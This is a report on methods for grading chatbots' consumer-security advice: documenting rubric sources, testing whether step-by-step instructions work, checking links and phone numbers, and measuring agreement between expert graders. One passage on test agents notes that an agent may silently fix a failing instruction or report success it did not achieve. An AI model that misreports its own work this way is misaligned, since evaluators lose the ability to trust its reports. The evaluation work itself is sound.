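The Tor rubric that Meiklejohn and colleagues print gives the wording and points for each of its five factual criteria, but no source or date. A grader doesn't need those details to mark an answer. The person who has to update the rubric a year later does. For the password question, the record might look like this:

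| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | States or implies that the user doesn't need to change a strong, unique password at regular intervals |
| Source | NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B |
| Edition | Revision 4 (2025) |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026, by the expert who wrote the rubric |
| Reason | People who must change passwords often choose weaker ones |
| Limits | Does not apply if someone else may know the password |
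| Inference | NIST addresses organisations, and the rubric extends the rule to individuals |
| Check again | When NIST issues a new edition, or after a year |

The edition matters because some facts in a document can change while others still hold. Between 2017 and 2025, NIST's position on periodic password changes only became firmer, but its minimum length for a password that is the only protection on an account rose from 8 characters to 15. A rubric writer who confirmed that the first fact was current could not assume the second was too.

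If a fact rests on an expert's experience, the record should name the expert and describe the experience. The record for a legal fact should name the country. If the researchers tested a product themselves, they should note the version and the date of the test, since nobody can repeat a test of an unknown version.

### When good sources disagree

Identity theft shows how official sources can differ without any being wrong. Chai and colleagues collected descriptions of it from five US government sources and AARP, a non-profit organisation for older Americans. Most mention fraudulent card charges as a possible result. Some connect the charges to new accounts opened in the victim's name, while others also include existing accounts. One AARP page distinguishes identity theft, which is stealing the information, from identity fraud, which is using it.

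To measure how much these differences matter, the researchers labelled 981 consumer complaints using a federal statute's definition of identity theft, which 427 met. They then asked five models to label the same complaints, first with no definition and then with each official description in turn.

When given no definition of identity theft, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 72% of the complaints it labelled as identity theft, by the researchers' count. The figure was 69% when the model was given text from the main website of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and 51% when the text came from the agency's consumer site. Even "according to the FTC" is therefore too vague for a rubric, which needs to record the specific page.

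When official text noticeably changes a model's labels, Chai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't know the topic well. A model passes their test only if its labels with each official description agree closely with its labels without one (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.85). None of the five models passed on identity theft, but GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on impostor scams, which the agencies describe more consistently.

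The method takes little work because it needs no labelled data, but its result depends on which sources the evaluator picks. In one run on identity theft, GPT 5.5 met the threshold for six of the eight descriptions. If the evaluator had left out the other two, the model would have passed, even though half the complaints it labelled as identity theft were about something else.

Rubric writers can use the same idea to test their own criteria by grading a few answers against each good source separately. If the marks differ, the criterion depends on the choice of source.

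Often the best solution is to give points for what the user should do and ignore the label. Someone with a strange charge on an existing card needs to contact the card issuer whether or not the charge counts as identity theft. If the sources disagree about the action itself, the rubric writer can look for a difference in their assumptions, such as the country or the kind of account, and give points to an answer that states the right condition. If no such difference explains the disagreement, the rubric should accept either position or leave the point out of the score, because choosing one side would reward chatbots for happening to agree with the rubric writer.

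### Vendors as sources

A company usually knows best what its product does. The research group at NYU recommends first-party documentation, along with government guidance and academic research, but tells evaluators to keep product marketing separate from evidence, even though both can appear on the same page.

FlexiSPY's documentation, for instance, can establish which phones the program runs on and what it records. A claim on the same page that nobody can detect the program would be a sales pitch to people who want to spy, and a survivor who believed it might stop looking. A VPN provider's help page can establish how to switch the service on, but it is a poor authority on whether the user needs a VPN, because the company profits if the answer is yes.

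Reputable sources can have this problem too. One misconception in the 2023 test was that nobody can change data once it is on a blockchain. A chatbot supported it and cited IBM's page explaining blockchain, which Chen and colleagues judged to contain false information.

A workable rule is to accept a vendor's word on features, settings, prices and policies, but to require independent evidence for claims about how well the product protects people or who should buy it. A vendor's statement against its own interest, such as a notice that attackers have stolen customers' data, deserves more trust than one that promotes its product.

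### Keeping a rubric up to date

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that advice that was correct when they wrote their rubrics may become obsolete. Leaving out questions about particular versions of an app slows this but can't prevent it. Their Tor rubric, for example, deducts 3 points from an answer that says governments can easily block all connections through Tor bridges. If governments learned to do that, a correct answer would lose 3 of 34 points, or about 9 percentage points.

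Such errors are likely to lower the newest models' scores most, because these models may have learned the new fact. A developer could then see a lower score after an update that improved the advice.

If 450 rubrics had eight factual criteria each, every round of checks would cover 3,600 facts and take 300 hours at five minutes per fact. It makes sense to check account recovery policies, product features and laws more often than explanations of how encryption works, and to check criteria worth 5 points before those worth 1.

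If several strong models start failing the same criterion in the same way, someone should check again whether the fact behind it is still correct. The models' agreement is only a reason to check, though. Chai and colleagues warn that false information about security can dominate the text that models learn from, so a whole group of models may repeat the same error.

Answers need dates as well. Chen and colleagues collected theirs within two days to reduce the chance that a chatbot would be updated partway through. A grader should use the facts from the date of a stored answer to judge whether it was good advice at the time. An evaluator who wants to recommend a chatbot now should ask all of them again and grade the new answers against current facts.

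Evaluators should give each revision of a rubric its own version number and publish that number with the scores. If they correct a criterion after testing half the models, they need to regrade those models. Otherwise a difference between two models may come only from the correction.

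## How can anyone tell whether step-by-step instructions would work?

Checking each fact separately can't show whether a set of instructions works. "Change your password" and "remove forwarding rules you don't recognise" are both sound advice, but someone who follows them in the wrong order on an infected laptop may still lose the account.

Chatbots also make more mistakes with instructions than with facts. In a study of 900 end-user questions, Prakash and colleagues rated 69% of GPT's answers to 299 how-to questions as fully accurate and 57% as fully thorough, compared with 76% and 72% for factual questions. They advised people not to rely on chatbots for how-to questions on any security topic. They tested models from 2024, so that advice may be too strict now.

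### Six things to check

Instructions can work only if the user has the access and device they require. When asked how to install Okta, a sign-in service for organisations, the chatbots gave instructions meant for system administrators. An ordinary employee probably couldn't carry out the first step. GPT also overstated the range of devices that can run antivirus software, so a smartwatch owner might look for a program that doesn't exist.

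Every menu, button and feature in the instructions has to exist. Directions to Safari's missing "Preferences" item fail this test. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 4 also failed it by claiming that Google Workspace, Google's package of services for organisations, can delete inactive accounts automatically. Google's own guide contradicts this.

The steps have to be in the right order. In the 2024 test, all three models recommended making a backup before removing malware from a computer. Prakash and colleagues counted this as an error because the backup could contain infected files. Backing up first isn't always a mistake, though, since removing malware can destroy data and a user may want copies of their documents. A fair criterion would penalise an answer only if it doesn't warn the user to scan the backup before restoring anything from it.

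The instructions have to cover the situations that matter, such as whether the user has an iPhone or an Android phone, and whether they can sign in or are locked out. The three models often left out platforms the user might have, or included steps for platforms that didn't apply.

The steps have to produce the promised result. One of the Carnegie Mellon prompts is about turning off WhatsApp's blue ticks, which show that someone has read a message. A chatbot earns credit on the checklist for warning that the ticks may still appear in group chats. Without that warning, a user could change the right setting and wrongly believe that nobody can see when they have read a message.

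Finally, the user needs a way to confirm the result and to undo it if something goes wrong. Another prompt asks which built-in apps on a Xiaomi phone are safe to disable, and tells the chatbot to list the apps without explaining how to remove them. Under the checklist, an answer would lose credit for any how-to instructions, including how to turn an app back on. But the checklist also covers the risk that disabling the wrong app can break basic functions of the phone. The evaluator has to choose between strictly enforcing the user's instruction and allowing recovery advice, and one sentence on restoring an app seems worth allowing.

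### Recovering a hijacked email account

Suppose a user writes, "Someone has got into my email. What should I do?" and a chatbot gives this invented answer:

> Sign out of all other devices. Choose a new password. Turn on two-factor authentication. Change the passwords for your bank and shopping accounts. Remove any recovery addresses and forwarding rules you don't recognise. Then scan your computer for malware.

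Each of these six steps is useful. To see whether they work together, an evaluator can imagine a particular intruder and work out what that person can still do after each step. This intruder knows the old password and has infected the user's laptop with malware that records typing. The intruder has also added a recovery address, which can receive password-reset links, and a rule that forwards them a copy of all incoming mail.

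| Step, carried out on the infected laptop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sign out of other devices | The intruder signs back in with the old password |
| Choose a new email password | The malware records it |
| Turn on two-factor authentication | The recorded password is no longer enough, but the intruder may be able to reset it through the recovery address |
| Change bank and shopping passwords | The malware records them, and the intruder receives copies of any reset emails |
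| Remove the recovery address and forwarding rule | The intruder loses both, but still has the recorded passwords |
| Scan for malware | The scan may remove the malware, but the intruder still has the recorded passwords |

The user has now followed every instruction, and the intruder has the passwords to their bank and shopping accounts. The same steps work much better if the user first moves to a clean device and keeps the laptop signed out until it is clean too. They can then choose a new email password, sign out all other devices, and remove the recovery address and forwarding rule. They should change the passwords for other accounts only after that. The Reddit user whose gaming account stayed open to an intruder may have had this problem.

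A rubric shouldn't require one exact sequence, because several are safe. In this case, the user has to move to a clean device first. They have to change the email password before signing out other devices, or the intruder can return. They have to complete both of those steps, and remove the recovery address and forwarding rule, before changing their other accounts. They can turn on two-factor authentication at any point after moving to the clean device. Of the 720 possible orders of the six steps, 15 meet these conditions, so a grader who accepted only one of them would mark 14 acceptable orders as wrong.

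The conditions don't specify whether to remove the recovery address before or after signing the intruder out. An intruder who is still signed in could add the address back, and one who has just been signed out could use it to reset the password before it is removed. Either order gives the intruder a short time to act, so the user needs to check the settings again at the end.

The invented answer would score 12 out of 12 on a rubric that gives 2 points for each of the six steps and ignores their order. The table adds criteria for what this rubric misses, again with illustrative points.

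| Part | Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | Says what to do if the user can no longer sign in | +5 | No | 0 |
| Order | Tells the user to move to a clean device before entering any new password | +5 | No | 0 |
| Order | Puts the removal of forwarding rules before password changes on other accounts | +3 | No | 0 |
| End state | States or implies that a new password alone makes the account secure | −5 | No | 5 |
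| Check | Tells the user to confirm at the end that no unfamiliar device, recovery address or forwarding rule remains | +5 | No | 0 |
| Undo | Tells the user to save backup codes when turning on two-factor authentication | +2 | No | 0 |

With these criteria included, the answer earns 17 out of 37 points, or 46% under HelpBench's formula. HelpBench's own criterion about order wouldn't detect the problem, because it is based on whether the most important information comes first, and an answer could open with an excellent warning but still list the steps in a dangerous order.

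The first criterion matters most if the intruder has changed the password, because the user then can't complete even the first step and needs the provider's recovery page. Some providers are more likely to accept a recovery attempt from a device and place the user has signed in from before, but the most familiar device may be the infected laptop. A good answer would suggest another device the user has already used with the account, such as their phone. Advice to "use a different computer" could make recovery harder, though it sounds equally safe.

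### Why reading the answer is not enough

By reading an answer, a grader can check the order of the steps and often see whether they cover a user who is locked out. But a grader can't tell from reading alone whether a button exists, because invented directions can look just like real ones, with the same arrows and bold type. Prakash and colleagues recorded incorrect or incomplete menu steps 169 times in the 1,244 answers they graded from all three models. This isn't a general failure rate, because only GPT answered the full set of questions.

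They suggest two causes: menus change after a model has learned them, and many products have similar procedures, so a model may combine steps from several of them. Both leave the user stuck, but an evaluator can sometimes tell them apart by checking older versions of the support page. If the menu item once existed, the answer is out of date, and if it never did, the model probably invented it or took it from another product.

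Even correct directions may work on only some devices. Apple renamed Safari's "Preferences" to "Settings" in 2022, so Gemini's directions were wrong for an up-to-date Mac but could still work on an older one. The Xiaomi checklist covers whether the answer allows for differences between regions, phone models and software versions, for example by saying "if present" beside an app's name.

Such wording is honest when the chatbot can't know which phone the user has, but it could also help the chatbot avoid blame. A chatbot that adds "if present" to every item can list apps that no Xiaomi phone has ever contained. A separate item in the checklist therefore penalises invented apps. A rubric for menu directions needs the same pair of criteria, so that a caveat about versions doesn't excuse a route that exists in no version.

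The WhatsApp checklist shows how hard it is to judge from reading alone whether instructions would work. One item requires an explicit path through the menus, such as Settings followed by Privacy, and another requires the answer to reflect "current WhatsApp app menus". A grader can't tell from the answer whether the path is current. An answer with an invented path could therefore earn credit for being explicit and escape a penalty because the grader finds the path plausible.

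Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by letting their three judge models look up the menus through web search. Search can't settle every case, though, because it may return a page about an older version and it can't show what the user's phone displays.

HelpBench avoided much of the difficulty by leaving out questions that depend on a particular version. An evaluator who includes them should specify the device, the versions of the app and operating system, the region and the date. If the question doesn't say which device the user has, the rubric can accept an answer that either gives directions for the main possibilities or asks which device it is.

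### Three ways to check the steps

The easiest check is to compare the answer with the official support page. For questions about a particular product, Prakash and colleagues used only that product's official documentation. This comparison catches many invented menus and missing steps, and the evaluator doesn't need an account with the service. But a support page may be out of date or omit a shorter route that also works. It also describes what should happen for a normal user, so it may be little help with an account that an intruder has altered.

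A person can instead follow the steps on a test device, exactly as written. An expert who is told to look for "Preferences" but sees "Settings" will choose it without thinking, and the answer's mistake will go unrecorded. It is better to have someone unfamiliar with the product carry out the steps while a second person records each hesitation and dead end.

For the email example, the evaluator can set up a test account as an intruder might leave it, with an unfamiliar recovery address, a forwarding rule and a session open on another device. After the tester follows the answer, the evaluator checks whether any of these remain and sends the account a message to see whether a copy still reaches the forwarding address. To simulate the malware, a program can record which device the tester used to enter each new password. This tests the end state directly and would expose the faults in the invented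 answer even if every menu item it names exists.

Instructions for recovering a locked account are harder to test. The provider decides whether to believe the person asking, and may consider how long they have used the account and where they usually sign in. A new test account has little of that history, and the provider may block it after repeated attempts. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the instructions are wrong, and instructions that work in a test may still fail for someone else.

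An evaluator can also test the instructions with a software agent, a program usually built on a language model that reads the screen and taps or types as a person would. Once the agent is running, the evaluator can repeat the test on many combinations of phone and software, and again after each update.

A capable agent can make the test less reliable, because it may find a menu that has moved and report success where a less confident person would have given up. The evaluator should tell the agent to stop at the first instruction it can't follow literally, and should record every action. The evaluator should also inspect the account or phone afterwards, because the agent may be wrong about what it achieved. Identity checks and fingerprint requests will stop the agent in some procedures.

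An agent can also complete a task without noticing that the task is dangerous. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models fell for a plainly fake deal on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus avoided it every time. If a chatbot's answer sent an agent with the same weakness to a fake recovery page, the agent could fill in the form, see a confirmation message and record that the instructions worked.

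The table compares the three methods. The costs are rough estimates.

| Method | Cost | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official support page | About five minutes per answer | Covers many products cheaply | May be out of date, and can't show what happens on an altered account |
| Person with a test device | Ten minutes or more per run, plus preparation | Shows where a user gets stuck and what the steps achieve | Covers only a few devices and versions |
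| Software agent | Considerable preparation, then little per run | Repeats the same steps on many versions | May correct mistakes silently or miss a scam |

Suppose an evaluator asks five chatbots the same 100 how-to questions. Checking the 500 answers against support pages would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. Having a person follow every answer on three devices would take 1,500 runs, or 250 hours at ten minutes each. But many answers will give the same route, so the evaluator can list the distinct routes and try each one once.

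A sensible plan is to check every answer against official pages, then have a person test those where failure could make the user lose an account or money, or put their safety at risk. Agents are most useful for finding instructions that used to work but no longer do, which a person can then recheck.

### Links and phone numbers

A web address, email address or phone number in an answer is also a step, and it is often easier to test than a menu instruction. Prakash and colleagues found that GPT gave email addresses in six answers and that none of the addresses was valid. Of the 123 web addresses it gave in 47 answers, five didn't open. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that, in HelpBench, a model told someone who had lost an account to contact a platform's "VP of Global Operations", and supplied a name and email address. They object that such advice can't work for large numbers of users, and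 presumably would object even if the address were correct.

Checking that a link opens isn't enough, because it may lead to a fake shop. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and what the brands' regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The risky sites included ones that impersonated real retailers and ones that sold knockoffs.

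About 9% of all answers contained a risky site. The chatbots recommended the site in 57% of those answers, mentioned it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. Roughly 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. This is a better measure of bad advice than the share of answers that contained one, which includes answers that warned the user.

Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the test collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky addresses 16% of the time. Some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. These mistakes resemble invented menu items, because the chatbot gave users what they asked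 for even though it didn't exist.

Podqi also counted abandoned addresses as risky. A scammer can later acquire such an address and open a fake shop there, so an evaluator should record who controls an address as well as whether it opens today.

Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, so it has an interest in finding a large one. It wrote the questions itself, and the study doesn't show how many people followed the links or lost money. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within a month, so a result from one day could be misleading a few weeks later.

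Others had already found similar problems. In June, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers. Landymore says some of these sites copied the defunct websites of well-known brands to steal banking details. Antipov also mentions earlier research by the security company Netcraft on phishing links in AI search tools' answers.

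Login pages need the same test, since someone who opens one is about to type a password. An evaluator could ask each chatbot where to sign in to a fixed list of banks, email providers and shops. The list would include small companies, because Podqi found risky links about half as often for well-known brands. The evaluator would check that each address belongs to the company, opens and leads to the page the chatbot described.

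Phone numbers need a slightly different check. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes the marketing agency's own test of seven AI models with 178 prompts about brands. The models gave a number for 91% of the prompts, and the agency says that only 64% matched the brand's customer service page. It also says that accuracy ranged from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. The 64% must measure something different from the figures for individual models, because an overall figure can't be lower than the worst model's.

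One possible explanation is that the 64% is a share of all prompts, including those for which the models gave no number. In that case, about 70% of the numbers they gave were right, which is closer to the range for individual models. The headline's 36% would then include cases in which the user got no number, which is less dangerous than getting a wrong one. A number that doesn't match the customer service page may still be right, since a company may have several. But 59% of the sources the models cited were third-party sites, where numbers may be old or scammers could tamper with them.

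To check a phone number in the instructions, the evaluator should find the company's website independently and compare the number with the one published there. For a bank, the number on the back of a card is another good reference. Calling the number in the instructions is a poor test on its own, because a fake call centre will answer and may sound convincing.

A rubric should distinguish a link that doesn't open from one that leads to a scam. Someone with a dead link loses time but can look elsewhere, while someone on a fake login page may hand over the account they were trying to save. Evaluators should therefore report dangerous links separately from the average score. To avoid rewarding chatbots for guessing, they should also give full credit to an answer that contains no link or phone number but tells the user to open the company's app or call the number on their card.

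## How far do human experts agree when they grade the same answer?

Two experts can use the same rubric, check the same sources and still give an answer different marks. HelpBench's experts gave the answer about the encrypted vault 56%. A grader who disagreed with them only on the two most debatable criteria, on order and excess information, would give it 44%, despite agreeing on the other 12.

Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of the variation between graders if it is random. It doesn't help if one expert is consistently stricter about a fault that is more common in one chatbot's answers than in another's. A gap of three percentage points between two chatbots' scores may then depend on who graded the answers, so evaluators need to measure how far their graders agree.

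### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. Some of those matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each kept the same number of each grade but assigned them to answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

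Suppose two experts grade 100 answers as safe or unsafe, first for a poor chatbot and then for a good one.

| | Poor chatbot | Good chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts say safe | 46 | 90 |
| Only the first says safe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says safe | 4 | 4 |
| Both experts say unsafe | 46 | 2 |

The experts agree on 92 answers in each case. For the poor chatbot, each expert calls 50 answers safe and 50 unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

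For the good chatbot, each expert calls 94 answers safe and 6 unsafe. Chance agreement is now 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

High raw agreement can occur with a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. But the low kappa here does reflect a real problem. Each expert flagged 6% of the good chatbot's answers as unsafe, but they agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them flagged. A reader who saw only the matching percentages wouldn't know that the experts had mostly flagged different answers.

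### When most of the advice is sound

Consumer security advice usually resembles the second case. For example, GPT 5.0's answers met 7% of HelpBench's negative factual criteria. Two graders who each ticked 7% of those criteria at random would agree 87% of the time, so raw agreement of 90% would be little better than guessing.

A common alternative to kappa is AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement differently. With two grades, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the graders call safe, so it can't exceed 0.5. For the good chatbot it is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. For the poor one, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

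Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that AC1 might always be the better choice. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials. Kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88.

Their data also show that AC1 can be high even when evaluators disagree about one category. One of the three evaluators put no trials in the community category, so they never all agreed that a trial belonged there. The same could happen if a security expert never recognised dangerous advice and called every answer safe.

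Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an even clearer example. Two graders say yes to the same 90 cases out of 100, and each says no to five cases that the other accepts. They never agree on a "no", yet AC1 is 0.89 and the B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer, is about 0.9, while kappa is −0.05.

They also describe an earlier proposal to report agreement separately for each grade. For the "unsafe" grade, agreement is twice the number of answers that both experts call unsafe, divided by the total number of times the two experts used that grade. For the good chatbot, this gives 4 ÷ 12, or 33%.

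| Measure | Poor chatbot | Good chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Agreement on "safe" | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 92% | 33% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Macro-F1 in this table is the plain average of the two agreement rates above it, so the rare grade counts as much as the common one. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical evidence, reports AC1 and macro-F1 alongside kappa because answers usually meet most of its criteria.

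For security advice, agreement on which answers are "unsafe" is probably the most useful single figure, since a missed danger harms the user more than an unnecessary objection does. Publishing the four counts from the first table is easiest, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they want.

Verbal labels for kappa need some caution. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cutoffs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the labels don't apply to AC1. An evaluator who switched from kappa to AC1 but kept the labels could report "almost perfect" instead of "fair" agreement for the same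 set of grades.

### What the security studies measured

The table lists agreement figures for experts in the main studies of security advice. It excludes survivors, who agreed poorly with one another when they rated how actionable the advice was.

| Study | Independent grading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (2023) | Two researchers labelled each answer's stance | Kappa of at least 0.80 |
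| 900 end-user questions | Four researchers graded 72 answers | Kappa of 0.73 for accuracy, 0.63 for thoroughness and 0.76 for directness; 100% agreement on relevance |
| Technology-facilitated abuse | Two researchers graded 30 answers | Kappa of 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety; 100% agreement on accuracy |
| HelpBench | A second expert reviewed the first expert's grades | No independent figure |

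The first three results look reassuring, but each describes a particular set of answers and a particular task.

In the study of technology-facilitated abuse, two researchers graded 30 answers over two rounds. Prakash and colleagues describe the agreement on completeness and safety as substantial, but the sample is small. If both researchers had called half the answers safe, a kappa of 0.73 would mean they agreed on 26 of the 30, and the margin of error for kappa would run from about 0.5 to almost 1.

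The result for accuracy is much weaker than it looks, because both researchers rated all 30 answers completely accurate. Kappa is undefined in that case, since chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. In the main evaluation, however, the researchers rated between 44% (GPT) and 62% (Ruth) of each chatbot's answers as less than completely accurate.

If 44% of answers were flawed, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 30 would be about three in 100 million. The researchers may have started with unusually easy questions, become stricter later, or missed early errors that they would have caught with more practice. If their standard changed, the figures for completeness and safety may also reflect an earlier one.

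The two researchers agreed on every answer in the sample, but neither identified an inaccurate answer in it, so their agreement is almost no evidence of whether they would agree on an inaccurate one. They then divided the remaining answers between them, and each reviewed the other's ratings. The accuracy figures for the four chatbots depend on these judgements, but nobody measured how reliable they were.

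A better sample would deliberately include enough faulty answers. An evaluator could give a second expert 30 answers that the first expert flagged and 30 that the first expert accepted, mixed together and without the grades. The accepted answers matter because they may contain faults the first expert missed. If only 7% of answers were faulty, a random sample would need about 430 answers to include 30 faulty ones. Since the mixed sample would have a much higher share of faulty answers than the full test, the evaluator would have to weight the results to estimate agreement across the full test.

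Prakash and colleagues, who used 900 end-user questions, measured agreement on a larger sample of 72 answers, each graded by the same four researchers. They reported Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. They calculated it after three rounds, so it measures agreement among trained graders rather than people new to the criteria.

Many of the 72 answers were also similar to each other. Fifty-two of them were answers to ten questions and 42 paraphrases of those questions. Researchers judged 39 of GPT's 42 answers to the paraphrases completely or mostly similar to its answers to the originals. Graders who agreed about the answer to one version of a question would probably agree about the answers to the others, so the sample is closer to 30 independent answers than to 72.

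Agreement was lowest on thoroughness, perhaps because omissions are harder to grade than errors. The perfect agreement on relevance has the same weakness as the accuracy result in the abuse study. All but 15 of GPT's 900 answers were fully relevant, so a typical sample of 72 would contain only one exception.

Fleiss's kappa also has the problem with lopsided grades. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking kappa for each category as well as overall. That would be particularly useful for these three-level scales, because the overall figure can hide poor agreement on "minimally accurate", which researchers seldom gave.

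Chen and colleagues had the simpler task of deciding whether each reply supported or rejected a misconception. Two researchers tested their labelling guide on 100 replies to ten misconceptions and reached a kappa of at least 0.80. Both then labelled all the remaining replies, meeting at intervals to settle differences, and their kappa before each discussion was again at least 0.80. This is the strongest procedure of the four because the agreement figure covers all the results, not just a practice sample. It would take much more work for long answers that need checking against several sources.

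In HelpBench, the expert who wrote a rubric also used it to grade one randomly chosen answer. A second expert then discussed the grades with the first and helped resolve every disagreement. Meiklejohn and colleagues don't report how often the two would have agreed without discussion. They concede that the team may have applied the delivery criteria inconsistently.

Grading by an expert who helped write neither the rubric nor the answer would be a fairer test of whether the rubric's wording is clear, because the expert who wrote the rubric already knows what each phrase was meant to cover.

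The Carnegie Mellon study reports 83% agreement between two researchers on whether prompts were about security, not on the quality of answers. Kim and colleagues checked their judge models by reading the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring answers for each combination of judge, chatbot and topic. This can expose absurd scores, but graders usually agree most easily on excellent and terrible answers.

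### How often doctors agree

In a much larger comparison from medicine, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave to chatbots' answers. Each mark records whether an answer meets one criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same criterion for the same answer, and these pairs disagreed 22.5% of the time.

Raw agreement was therefore about 78%. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. Those overall figures would give a kappa of roughly 0.37, far below the values in the security studies.

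Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. That range can't be raw agreement across all cases if physicians disagreed on only 22.5% of them. It probably refers to macro-F1, which they say ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes.

The comparison doesn't prove that security experts agree more than doctors do. HealthBench's analysis covers 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, and most of them require graders to judge quality. A HelpBench criterion such as "States that blocking is possible" leaves less room for disagreement. HelpBench's delivery criteria are more like HealthBench's, since graders have to decide how much information a question "warrants".

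Physicians didn't agree especially well where the stakes were high. They disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, the second-highest rate among seven groups of criteria. Experts could be similarly divided over warnings about a violent partner, because they have to decide how likely the danger is and how explicit the warning should be.

Replacing a few graders would have done little to reduce disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual marking, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being marked explained another 15.8%of the variation, and the rest came from the particular case or from inconsistency in a physician's own judgement.

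They also found that physicians disagreed most about middling answers. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the lowest-rated group, where fewer than half the marks were favourable, and on 1.9% in the highest-rated group. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since almost unanimous marks can't contain much disagreement, but it still suggests that a practice sample should include plenty of borderline answers.

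### Why experts disagree

Suppose a user writes, "My ex keeps getting into my email. What should I do?" and a chatbot replies, "Change your password and turn on two-factor authentication." One expert grades the answer safe and another unsafe. They could disagree for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Experts may disagree because the criterion is unclear. In the abuse study, Prakash and colleagues define safety as whether an answer contains anything that could endanger the survivor if followed. One expert might apply this only to harmful instructions, while another might also count a sensible instruction that lacks a warning. The researchers evidently meant to include missing warnings, which make up most of the safety faults they list. For this question, replacing "Is the answer safe?" with a statement such as "Warns that changing the password may alert the ex" could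 fix the problem.

A written rule can also settle awkward cases. In the 2023 test, about 3% of ChatGPT's replies began by calling a misconception true and then contradicted it. Chen and colleagues labelled these by the whole reply, so they counted as correct. The rule makes it easier for graders to agree, but high agreement may mean only that they share a convention. A user who stops reading after "Yes, it is true" could still be misled.

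The question may lack context that the experts need. The user hasn't said whether their ex lives with them or has ever been violent, so one expert imagines a former partner in another city and the other imagines someone in the next room. An evaluator can add the missing fact to the question or accept an answer that covers both possibilities. Adding facts makes grading easier but makes the question less like the ones people really ask.

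HealthBench supports this explanation. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and in 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the questions were clearer.

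Experts who have the same facts may still use different threat models. Suppose the user adds that the ex moved out last month. One expert thinks the ex is probably guessing passwords, so changing them is the right response. The other thinks the ex may have installed spyware before leaving, which could capture the new passwords too. If each expert writes down the likely attacker, their access and the likely harm before grading, the team can see these differences and agree on which threats the rubric should cover.

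Finally, experts may agree on the facts and the threats but disagree about the advice. Antivirus software is a possible example. Prakash and colleagues faulted chatbots for recommending it without qualification, because research suggests that it isn't always necessary or effective. Another expert might answer that a simple recommendation protects more people than a discussion of exceptions. Rewriting the criterion can't settle this disagreement. If better evidence can't either, the rubric should treat the point like any other on which good sources disagree.

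Real disputes between experts may be less common than they seem. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself, almost the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty, possibly because doctors who are unsure which treatment is best can still agree that a chatbot should acknowledge the uncertainty. Security experts could write similar criteria, such as giving credit to answers that explain when antivirus software is worth having.

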